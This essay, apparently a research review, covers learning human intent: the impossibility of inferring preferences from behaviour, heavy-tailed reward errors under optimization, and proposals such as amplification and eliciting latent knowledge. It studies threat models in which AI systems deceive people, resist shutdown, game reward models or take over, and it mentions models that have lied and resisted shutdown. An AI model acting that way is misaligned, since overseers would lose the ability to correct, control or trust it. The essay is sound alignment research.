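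The table shows what the person would do but not which of those actions were mistakes, and a system needs that information to do better than the person. Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't help, because the predictions include the mistakes. Developers can normally choose between two models by comparing their predictions, but here two models may predict equally well and differ in which actions they would improve. Treating mistakes as random slips works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano thinks it probably can't work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that any principled account of what the human brain is optimising would yield a goal that anyone would want an AI to serve, since the most likely candidate is something like reproductive success.

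Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by two things. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. If π is the person's complete behaviour, the pair (*p*, R) is compatible with it when

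*p*(R) = π.

Watching a person can reveal at most their policy π, which is what they would do in each situation. Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces π regardless. An AI that doesn't know which reward function is right can lose a lot. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

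Impossibility results of this type are common in machine learning, and a preference for simple explanations usually gets round them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not do so here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A short program can apply its planner to its reward function and so obtain π. A little more code can then build three crude pairs out of π. A rational planner gets a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. An anti-rational planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward, gets the same rewards with a minus sign. An indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the reward, gets a reward of zero everywhere. So for each crude pair,

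complexity of crude pair ≤ complexity of simplest pair + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the extra code and does not depend on the person. The crude pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour. And whichever pair (*p*, R) really does describe the person sensibly, the pair (−*p*, −R) produces the same behaviour and costs only a couple of minus signs more.

The constant *c* in this result is small only in a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the right answer the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the crude ones. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to record the size of each such effect. It would also depend on someone's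 judgement that the effect was a bias, and such judgements vary between cultures and even from one day to the next. The argument against simplicity doesn't need this conjecture, because a rule that cannot distinguish R from −R is already useless for deciding what to do for someone.

Suppose Ana is in pain and can choose between two drugs. Drug A would reduce her pain by 6 points and drug B by 4, and she takes drug A. An AI that can design new drugs has to find a drug better than either.

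| Reading of Ana | Reward from drug A | Reward from drug B | How she chooses | What the AI should make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and wants relief | 6 | 4 | Takes the highest reward | A drug that removes all her pain |
| Anti-rational, and wants pain | −6 | −4 | Takes the lowest reward | A drug that makes her pain worse |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes drug A regardless | Anything, since nothing is better or worse |

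All three readings fit Ana's choice exactly, and watching her choose again wouldn't show which is right. If a pharmacist offered her a drug that reduced her pain by 10 points, she would take it, and each reading predicts this as long as its planner covers the new choice. Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour, and an anti-rational Ana would say the opposite of what she wanted. The readings are interchangeable for an AI that only imitates Ana. But to do better than Ana, an AI has to keep the reward a reading assigns to her and replace her planner with its own better one, and then the readings lead to different actions.

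The second reading is implausible, but opposite rewards can both be sensible explanations of the same behavior. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. In this situation the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and Alice is rational under both. An observer who could follow her reasoning, and knew what each part of it referred to, might be able to tell which reward she has. This gives some support to Wentworth's plan to look inside a network, although the example concerns a human's wants.

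### Language models and the missing assumptions

People can still tell what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong later argued that language models have nevertheless acquired them. People constantly write about what counts as a mistake, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns their normative assumptions, at least as descriptions.

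Armstrong was answering the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had questioned whether the theorem mattered in practice. Garry Kasparov won one of his 1997 chess games against the computer Deep Blue, and Russell thought it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that he had sometimes tried to lose at chess to his own young daughter and failed. He then described to the language model GPT-3 a queen move by Kasparov that wasn't the best available. When he set the move in the match against Deep Blue, with $700,000 at stake, GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When he set it in a game Kasparov was playing with his young daughter to encourage her, GPT-3 answered that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game. A reader got the same results from a version that OpenAI had trained with human feedback,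 but mostly unhelpful answers from the original version. Pretraining may have supplied the assumptions, but the model needed further training to use them reliably.

This seems a good reply to the most extreme form of the theorem. Enormous amounts of text treat pain as bad, so a language model will not conclude that Ana wants more of it. Writing is behaviour too, and developers who rely on it are assuming that people mostly mean what they write. That is a normative assumption, but one that nearly everyone would accept.

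In a related method, *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, so that it learns to infer rewards from behaviour without any theory of how people plan. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards even from very poor attempts about as accurately as those attempts allowed. With unlimited data, the method is as accurate as any could be, but only if it is used on the same kind of behaviour as in the examples. Learning from human writing, a vast and untidy collection of similar examples, presumably depends on a similar condition. One reader of Armstrong's reply also doubted that this collection is very accurate, because people find their goals hard to put into words.

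Models pick up some wrong assumptions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked language models from 2024 to predict which gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the highest average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. In a second experiment, the models were given someone's choice of sweets and judged how strongly it suggested that the person liked a particular one. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with the ranking by human participants.

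The two results are consistent because people also overestimate how rational others are. The models had learned how people interpret one another, which Armstrong's reply depends on, including this common error. A system that overestimates people's rationality will mistake some of their errors for what they want, and will then act on those errors more effectively than people could themselves.

Armstrong had earlier given his own reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar cases. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* uses the example of clickbait, roughly what people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see. Programmers can train a network to recognise it because they and the users share most of their assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake. But those assumptions are a patchwork left by evolution, so Armstrong expects them to give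 bad results in new circumstances until programmers add further assumptions to fix them. He repeated the caveat when he wrote about language models, noting that nobody has a definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future situation.

How serious this is depends on what is new about the case. No text discusses the molecule that would cure Ana, but that hardly matters, because plenty of text discusses pain. A new instance of a known mistake is also manageable. If Ana chose the weaker drug because it came in a nicer box, someone who assumed she was fully rational would conclude that she wanted the box. A language model would identify the choice as a mistake, even if nobody had written about that box, because people have written a lot about being taken in by packaging.

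The assumptions help much less when a plan changes what people want. Armstrong gives the example of a machine that presses one button until somebody operates a switch, then presses another. We know its whole program but can still give three natural accounts of what it wants. The switch may be like coercive brain surgery, which stops the machine from pursuing its real goal. It may be like a release from social obligations, which lets the machine pursue its real goal. Or it may change which button the machine enjoys pressing.

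Suppose an AI designing a new kind of society proposes a treatment that removes people's desire for privacy. Almost everyone would refuse it beforehand but be content after having it. The treatment in some respects resembles brainwashing, getting over shyness and acquiring a taste, and people have written a great deal about all three. A language model could give an opinion, perhaps a thoughtful one, but it would depend on which comparison the model treated as closest. Human writing does not settle whether people would be wrong to refuse the treatment or wrong to be glad of it.

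## The case that a nearly right model of human wants fails under strong optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think that small mismatches with human wants become fatal once a powerful enough system acts on them. A language model that misjudges the privacy treatment has such a mismatch, though it concerns one odd case and people forgive each other worse misjudgements every day. In the argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Carlsmith reconstructs it in his November 2025 essay, training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high ratings. People would find the world that best satisfies those drives worthless. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world, so it would.

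### Small differences at the extremes

A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and nobody watching them could easily have predicted ice cream. The difference between wanting sugar and wanting nourishment hardly mattered until people had the technology to satisfy one without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect new technology to expose similar gaps between an AI's drives and what its developers intended.

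The argument is a version of an older one about the fragility of value. Suppose a system has every human value except a dislike of boredom. It might work out the best hour a person could have and fill the future with copies of it. Yudkowsky no longer expects developers to get that close to human values. He now expects that some of an AI's drives will roughly match human wants in training, but that outside training something very different from what anyone hoped for will satisfy those drives best.

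A commenter on the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* summarises Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model of why leaving something people value out of an optimiser's goals can do so much harm. In the model, people value several things, getting more of any of them always uses resources, and resources are limited. An optimiser whose goals include only some of these things takes resources away from all the others. For example, a machine planning a city only for housing, transport and safety would build over the parks. The commenter finds this unsurprising, because the model assumes that every improvement uses resources. In the same model, people do fairly well if they optimise gradually and keep changing the machine's goals, but this depends on someone noticing in time that the parks were left out.

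Carlsmith accepts the fragility of value for systems that pursue long-term goals extremely hard, but says nobody has worked out the argument rigorously. The usual reasoning also seems to prove too much, because it implies that slight differences between two people's values would be disastrous if either had enough power. The claim has exceptions too, since a system that cared somewhat about how things went by other people's standards would leave them something they valued.

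### Whether good behaviour keeps pace with ability

A system will reach these extremes only if its abilities carry over to unfamiliar situations and its good behaviour does not. Soares predicts this, whereas Millidge expects alignment to generalise further than capabilities. Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured hunger and sexual desire because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. Human intelligence later worked in areas far from ancestral life, such as rocket engineering. People eventually became able to understand genetic fitness, but they didn't come to desire it, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

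Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI pursues goals that its operators describe in English, lets them remove it from a game and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities leap forward, and it starts to avoid shutdown and deceive people when that helps. Soares thinks many kinds of training lead towards the same accurate ways of thinking, because a simple logical structure underlies them all. That structure doesn't determine what the thinker aims for, and nothing comparable leads its aims towards human ones. As the AI gets better at thinking, its trained willingness to accept shutdown also tends to weaken, because shutdown would frustrate almost any aim.

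A related argument is that an AI is more likely to discover and correct errors in its factual beliefs than errors in its values. Suppose an AI has learned a wrong figure for the strength of steel. Its bridges will collapse in simulations, and if it wants them to stand, it has a strong reason to find the error. Now suppose its training was meant to teach kindness but also rewarded flattery, so it likes making people depend on it. No similar failure reveals the problem. The AI may notice this desire, but it will judge the desire by the wants it already has. Training is lopsided in the same way. A badly designed task usually still makes a system more capable, because doing well at it takes skill, but it can easily teach the wrong values.

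This seems right about motives but less clearly right about models of intent. What people want is a fact about the world, so a system that is wrong about it will mispredict what they say and do. It can correct that error much as it corrects the figure for steel, at least where people have a view. But it would then change its conduct only if it already cared about serving people. Where nobody can judge the result, as with a new kind of society, the system may have no evidence for correcting even its model of what people want.

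Good behaviour in training can't establish how a system will behave elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues warn that systems which match in training may differ in other settings, as do Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) in *You Are What You Eat*. This doesn't show that the difference will usually be harmful.

The comparison with evolution is also disputed. Most people still want children, and humans have not died out, so it isn't obvious that natural selection failed by the standard of genetic fitness. Carlsmith adds that evolution involved no deliberate testing of creatures in unusual circumstances. A designer who ran such tests could easily have discovered that early humans did not care about genetic fitness for its own sake.

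### Choosing the best of many plans

A simple probability example shows how much harm an error can do when a system searches through many plans. Let V be a plan's true value to people and X the error in the system's estimate, so the plan's score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and that V has a standard deviation of 1 and X a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of U is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118.

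The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning plan therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.118 ≈ 3.6. A formula in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the true value to expect from a plan with a given score:

expected V = U × Cov(U, V) / Var(U) = U × 1/1.25 = 0.8U.

The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.9. A perfect judge would have found a plan worth 3.24, so the error loses only about a tenth of the possible benefit. Searching more plans still improves the result, since the best-scoring of a million is worth about 4.4.

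This result depends on large errors being extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Financial returns behave roughly like this. The table compares the normal error with a heavy-tailed error that has the same mean and standard deviation but follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom.

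| Plans searched | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

With heavy tails, the top-scoring plan in the largest search typically scores above 30 but is barely better than a plan picked at random. When the error is normal, each extra unit of error is less likely than the last, so a very high score most likely comes from a good plan with a moderate error. When the error is heavy-tailed, extra units become relatively more likely as the error grows, and a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary plan with one enormous error.

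Kwa and colleagues prove that both patterns hold in general when the error is independent of true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than true value's tail, selecting plans for ever higher scores brings their expected true value back to the average of all plans. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the same selection makes expected true value grow without limit.

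They also show that the KL penalty used in RLHF does not reliably prevent the bad case. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. A system could copy its reference model except that, one time in a thousand, it chose an output with an error above 10,000. Its average reward would rise by at least 10 and its KL divergence from the reference model would be only about 0.02 nats, but it would be no more useful than before.

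One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that a return to the average is hardly a catastrophe, because everyone started there. The reply was that this depends on the system's options. A random action by a weak system does little, but a random plan carried out by a superintelligence might scramble the world.

### Which kind of error a superhuman plan invites

As far as Kwa and colleagues could tell, the reward models they tested were the harmless kind. They collected scores from two open reward models on random text and on 16,000 replies by a chat model, and most of the scores roughly followed a normal curve. They also searched for the strings that would score highest, though they could not search every possible string. Using the best string they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by a few hundredths of a point, but the string was so improbable that this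 would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

Superhuman plans are very different from chat replies. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post from the same project, expects heavy tails to be much more likely when rewards depend on open-ended events in the real world. A reader asked in the comments why error should have a heavier tail than value. The reply said that measures very commonly fail once people pursue them, and that systems that cheat their reward often get enormous scores. It also acknowledged that errors might stay small if the reward model were as capable as the system it judged and developers kept updating it. Value could also have the heavier tail. For example, if a few cures are worth vastly more than all the rest, a hard search for high scores will mostly find them.

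Whether the errors depend on true value may matter more than the shape of their tail. Earlier experiments by OpenAI researchers found that training too hard against a reward model makes results worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent. In their example, the model scores every plan correctly unless the plan's true value lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The model makes no mistakes about excellent plans. Yet as the required score rises, almost every plan that reaches it is a mediocre one overrated by chance, so the expected true value of the plans that pass stays below 1.

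A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* thought the assumption that error is independent of true value was least plausible where it matters most. An expert who reads a proposal usually forms a decent opinion of it, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In that case the proposal itself causes the error, so the error does not resemble random noise.

The extreme case is a siren world, a possible future that looks irresistible to anyone who inspects it but hides something horrible where they won't look. A malicious AI could design one that seems to confirm the inspector's deepest hopes a little more with each closer look. A search for the future that best passes people's tests can also find one that nobody designed. Any such tests are much simpler than the future itself, so some futures will pass them better than any good one does. If the inspectors look for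 signs of happiness, a society whose members proclaim their happiness all day will score higher than one whose members are happy but spend their time on other things. Adding another test doesn't remove the problem, because the search will then favour futures that pass that test too.

A smaller search is safer. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, and so few are unlikely to include one that happens to be perfectly suited to fooling its inspectors, as long as nobody chose the options for their power to impress. But a search small enough to avoid deceptive plans may also miss excellent ones, which is also a drawback of quantilization.

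So the answer depends on the task. A million attempts at a machine-checked proof do no harm, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is. A plan for a new kind of society is much closer to the siren case, because the judge is a person, or a model trained on people's judgments, and a plan can score well by swaying the judge.

### Carlsmith's reply

These arguments concern systems that search for whatever their model of human wants ranks highest. Carlsmith thinks developers should avoid building such systems. Yudkowsky calls an AI "sovereign" if its values are so good that it could safely shape the entire future without accepting any correction. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce one. He proposes aiming for an AI that follows instructions and refuses "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He points out that even a sovereign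 AI with perfect values would take over, so getting the values right would not keep people in charge.

The refusals he has in mind apply to actions, regardless of their outcomes. People who refuse to lie ask whether a particular statement would be a lie. They would tell the truth today even if it meant telling five lies next week, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies. An instruction-following AI would likewise check whether an action follows its instructions. It would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then follow no further instructions. If someone asked it to make money over ten years, it would plan for that outcome, but only because the instruction called for it.

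Carlsmith argues that this kind of motive tolerates error much better than a long-term goal does. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If an AI that cared about honesty would be safe, the schmonest AI isn't necessarily dangerous, because the two concepts may also agree in the situations it meets in use. People already differ a little over what counts as honest. If Sally is trustworthy in an unusual situation and Bob has a slightly different idea of honesty, that difference is a reason for some doubt about Bob, but hardly a reason to expect betrayal.

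Carlsmith uses image classifiers as a real example. A doctored picture of a gorilla can make a classifier report a school bus, a mistake no person would make, so it clearly doesn't see as people do. It still does well on most new photographs. Carlsmith thinks that refusing rogue actions is like recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, whereas pursuing a long-term goal is like producing the most catlike image possible, which magnifies any flaw in the concept of a cat. An honest person also rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

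Even an AI that looked for the schmonest possible action might only do something peculiar, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal but is of no particular use for making the present action schmonest. Joe Carlsmith therefore thinks the pessimists' argument that slightly wrong values, pursued to the limit, lead to a worthless world is not enough. They also need to show that slightly wrong standards of conduct, which produce identical behaviour in training, probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. In a December 2025 talk, he said he would like to see such an argument but didn't think one existed yet.

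Carlsmith also questions the step from strange drives to takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that among many drives at least one will be insatiable, so the AI will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that an insatiable drive can still be outweighed by others. An AI might dislike the methods a takeover requires, fear the consequences of failing, or be content enough with its situation.

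Carlsmith takes some encouragement from the record of AI systems up to late 2025. Models had lied, cheated and resisted shutdown, but mostly to finish a task or pursue some recognisable goal. None had reasoned that its ideal world would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore take over. He complains that pessimists count each bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the far more common good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

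### His concessions and the pessimists' answers

Carlsmith concedes that several problems would arise even if an AI's concepts were perfectly human. An AI that wants some distant result but is forbidden to lie will look for a way to get power using only true statements. Developers can forbid that as well, but there may always be another route that they haven't thought of. If the prohibition on lying is too weak, the AI will break it when enough is at stake, but if it is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with the tiniest risk of breaking it and be useless for anything else. A more advanced AI might also come to understand the world in terms to which its old concept of lying no longer applies.

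Alien motives make matters worse because they are harder to predict. They could also include a long-term goal that leads the AI to behave well only until it can safely stop, and Carlsmith is very worried about this. His optimism is mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help researchers make their successors safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain systems smarter than people, and thinks researchers should try hard to find an alternative.

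Some of his readers thought the good record proved very little. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI interested only in reward would also behave well as long as it couldn't escape control. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives another reason for caution. People could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reading their work, so those models had not yet posed the harder problem of overseeing systems whose work people can't understand.

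The same commenter doubted that training would instil prohibitions deeply. Developers mainly reward AI systems for getting things done, so the commenter expects most of a system's intelligence to go into finishing the task, with the prohibitions added on top. The system would then treat a request to stop as one more obstacle. The commenter would prefer to make keeping people in control the AI's main goal, so that it would use its planning ability to uphold the restriction instead of getting around it. But that would again give the system an outcome to optimise, which developers could get slightly wrong.

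A questioner at Carlsmith's talk argued that two people may agree about everything in ordinary life and still disagree completely once they search hard for the best possible action, because the search will lead them to bizarre options. The image classifier does well on new photographs partly because nothing is searching for pictures that fool it. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a good reason to worry. He thought a simple refusal was less exposed to it, but admitted that a planner with a long-term aim might find a way around the refusal by searching.

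This seems to be the most serious objection for superhuman tasks, because a long and intense search is one of the most likely ways to find a plan that no human could produce. Tasks that need a longer or more intense search are also less like sorting photographs.

Another questioner described a company that must hand its research over to an AI with an entirely new design invented a week earlier, because a rival is only two months behind. Carlsmith accepted that safety methods developed for the old design might not work on the new one. A third questioner suggested that an AI's willingness to accept correction can only erode, because an AI that loses it will resist having it restored. Carlsmith answered that people could use cooperative AIs to counteract the erosion, which assumes that it is slow enough for people to notice.

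### What acceptable conduct would have to cover

If Carlsmith is right, an AI's model of intent only has to identify which actions are acceptable in each situation the AI actually meets, which is much less than a complete ranking of every possible outcome. The set of acceptable actions can be definite even where the ranking is not. The citizens of a planned society might never agree on which of two constitutions is better, but they could still agree that the AI must not rig the vote or hide the effects it expects each constitution to have. Likewise, engineers who can't tell whether a waste store will stay sealed for 100,000 years can still insist that the AI report its doubts about the rock.

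It is also sometimes unclear what conduct is acceptable. People might disagree about whether an AI may offer the privacy treatment to someone who would refuse it now but be glad of it later, or about how persuasive the offer may be. Carlsmith's standard allows some uncertainty, because an AI can turn down a doubtful action if it has a harmless alternative, such as asking or doing nothing. But an AI that turns down everything unfamiliar will be no use for superhuman work.

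Refusing rogue actions also doesn't make an AI's plan good. Suppose people tell an obedient AI to find the constitution they would rate highest. It could search a million drafts and hand over one that only looks excellent, without lying, disobeying or seizing anything. To prevent that, the rules for acceptable conduct would have to require the AI to tell people what they missed when they inspected the draft.

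## The case for extending human judgment by a procedure

People who learn what they missed in a draft constitution may change their minds about it. So they may already want, or not want, a plan they can't yet judge, in the sense that they would accept or reject it after a suitable process of learning and reflection that starts from who they are now. On this view, an AI's model of intent has to predict that process or carry it out, because nobody knows the answer yet. The proposals differ mainly in how much they let people change during the process.

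### What people would want if they knew more

In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that giving Fred box A would not really help him. He uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and proposes that a superintelligent AI should start from the extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole.

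Fred only needs more knowledge, but someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks needs more thought, because after another week of thinking they would see a simpler way. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to extrapolate people towards who they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he thinks never justifies killing, and if he hated less he would be horrified by the idea. The AI should conclude that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. And because people change their minds partly by living and arguing with others, the AI should extrapolate them together rather than separately.

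The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people could block a faint, confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky describes three things that should make the AI more careful. "Spread" means the extrapolation could come out in many ways. "Muddle" means it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

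All three should count much more against doing something than against preventing something. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down.

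Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting point. The AI would work out which procedure people's extrapolated selves would prefer and could then adopt it in place of its own. Within two days of writing the rules on agreement, he had second thoughts about them, because a procedure that requires compromise on everything may make its mistakes too hard to correct. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as new code with the most coherent support among humanity's possible reflective equilibria. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's general principles and particular judgments fit together.

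Yudkowsky leaves open whether anyone should check the result. He considers a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But if Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Giving people today a veto could therefore block real moral progress, but without one, people might not notice if the extrapolation failed.

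### Building a large judgment from small ones

Christiano's proposal, amplification, relies on a large number of ordinary people each doing an ordinary amount of thinking, whereas coherent extrapolated volition requires predictions about a wiser humanity that doesn't exist.

Suppose a judge has an hour to decide whether a constitution would protect poor regions. An hour is too short, so the judge splits the question into ten smaller ones, such as how the tax clause works and who appoints the courts, and gives each one to a helper. Each helper also has an hour and can split the question again. Six rounds of splitting produce a million small questions. The helpers then combine the answers and pass them back up until the judge can combine the answers to the original ten.

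Nobody can hire a million helpers for every question, so a model takes their place. Developers first train it to imitate a person answering alone. A person then answers harder questions with the model's help, and developers train a new model to imitate the two working together. Each repetition approximates a taller tree of helpers. In principle, the final model's answers would follow from human judgments even though no human could have reached them alone.

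Mistakes accumulate, however. If the answer depends on 111 people (the judge, ten helpers, and the hundred people who help them) and each is right 99% of the time, everyone is right only about a third of the time. Asking five people each question and taking the majority answer raises the chance that every answer is right to 99.9%, but only if their mistakes are independent. If most people fall for the same kind of argument, a majority vote won't help, and five copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

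Around 2020, Barnes and Christiano found a related problem in debate, a method in which two AIs argue before a human judge. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing an error that nobody can locate. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to a faulty step. Splitting a problem into pieces small enough for a human to judge therefore doesn't guarantee that a human will find the faulty piece.

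Some judgments may also be impossible to split. Helpers could probably divide the work of judging the tax clause, but a helper who has read one page about life under the constitution may have little to say about whether that life would be lonely.

### Judging the background knowledge

A tree of people also lacks any knowledge that a network has learned from data but people haven't. A network trained on vast numbers of geological measurements might forecast what will happen to a nuclear waste store better than a committee of any size. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a way for people to use such knowledge without having to trust the network's forecast. They judge background notes that someone could use to make the forecast.

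In the dog example, Barnes has a computer search for written instructions *z* on how to recognise each breed. People say how plausible the instructions are in themselves, which gives Prior(*z*). They also say how likely each known label *y* would be for its photo *x* if the instructions were true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, and the search looks for the *z* that maximises

log Prior(*z*) + sum of log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) over the labelled photos.

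People then use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photos, including huskies on grass, and a final model learns from those labels. The model doesn't have to extrapolate from snowy huskies, because people have already labeled some of the new photos.

Suppose people find "a husky looks like a wolf" a million times more plausible than "a husky has white pixels below it". If both fit the labels equally well, the first is preferred. But if the second made each correct label twice as likely as the first did, 20 photos would cancel its disadvantage, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Human judgments of plausibility therefore decide between rules that fit the data about equally well, but enough data can outweigh them. That is desirable when people have mistaken ideas about, say, rocks, but less so when the labels contain a systematic error that an implausible rule happens to fit.

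For the waste store, *z* might explain how water moves through a certain rock over thousands of years. Geologists could assess that explanation and use it to make the forecast, instead of having to judge an unsupported claim about the next 100,000 years. This seems an advance, because people know what they want from the store and lack only the geological knowledge. For a new kind of society, notes on how people behave under unfamiliar institutions would help, and past records could test those notes, but no record could show whether it is good to be content without privacy.

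Useful notes may be far too long for anyone to read, though people could consult them through amplification. Barnes worries more that some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, can't be put into words efficiently. One alternative to written notes is to let *z* be a neural network with labels on its parts. A blind person could hardly identify dogs from instructions about individual pixels, but could do so with working detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats. The labels might be false. For example, a snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the original photos, although a person might notice that it responds without any sign of ears or fur. Nobody knows whether everything a network knows can be put in a form that people understand. Barnes calls the method more a research proposal than an algorithm.

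### Honest answers to simple questions

People might not need to understand most of what an AI knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagines an AI that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to follow. The camera may show a diamond because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. The owner needs only an honest answer to "Is the diamond still there?", even without understanding how the tampering works. The report doesn't solve the problem of training an AI to answer honestly rather than act as a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after watching the camera. But an appendix argues that honest answers to such questions could be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very powerful AI.

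The appendix calls this "narrow" elicitation. It covers questions that already make sense to the person asking and would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. Suppose someone takes a minute to replace a chair piece by piece with identical-looking parts. People can argue about whether it is still the same chair, and the AI doesn't have to settle that. But it would plainly be false to say the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

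The cause of a reassuring appearance is what matters. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, the AI may attribute his answer to chance, even if tiny machines nudged one of his neurons, because Alice had no better explanation in mind. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, she assumes that he remembers it. If a machine in his hollowed-out brain is producing the word, the AI must not say that he learned it at school. Similarly, people who see a healthy-looking crowd on camera need to know whether they are seeing healthy people or actors, automata or a moving picture.

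None of this tells an AI whether a strange new form of life has moral value. Christiano and colleagues never ask it that. They build up the goal through a chain of delegates:

1. A person considers the versions of themselves that might exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI does. One has eaten, say, and another has missed a meal. Honest answers confirm that each is what it appears to be.
2. The person picks the version to whom they would most like to hand over their decisions. They may also pick somebody else whom they think wiser.
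3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick next, and repeats this many times.
4. The AI then chooses the present action that it expects the last delegate to like best.

Today's person only has to judge what happens in a day. The delegates' understanding gradually grows, so the last may have well-founded views on questions the first could not have asked.

An AI can't predict such distant opinions in detail, but Christiano and colleagues think it doesn't have to, because it can be fairly sure that later delegates will want to have stayed safe and in control. So the AI should protect people, gain resources and influence that they can use in many ways, and wait for them to decide what to do. This assumes that the AI can keep people safe and reasonably happy in the meantime, and that the people in the chain reason sensibly. Honest answers from the AI are also very important, because an AI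 that gathers influence for people may look much like one that gathers it for itself. Christiano and colleagues present the chain as an illustration and don't claim it is precise or even necessarily desirable.

### A new society through the chain of delegates

Suppose an AI is considering three options for Leila's city. It could impose a new kind of society at once, including the treatment that removes people's desire for privacy. It could open one district under the new rules, without the treatment, and let residents leave. Or it could change nothing.

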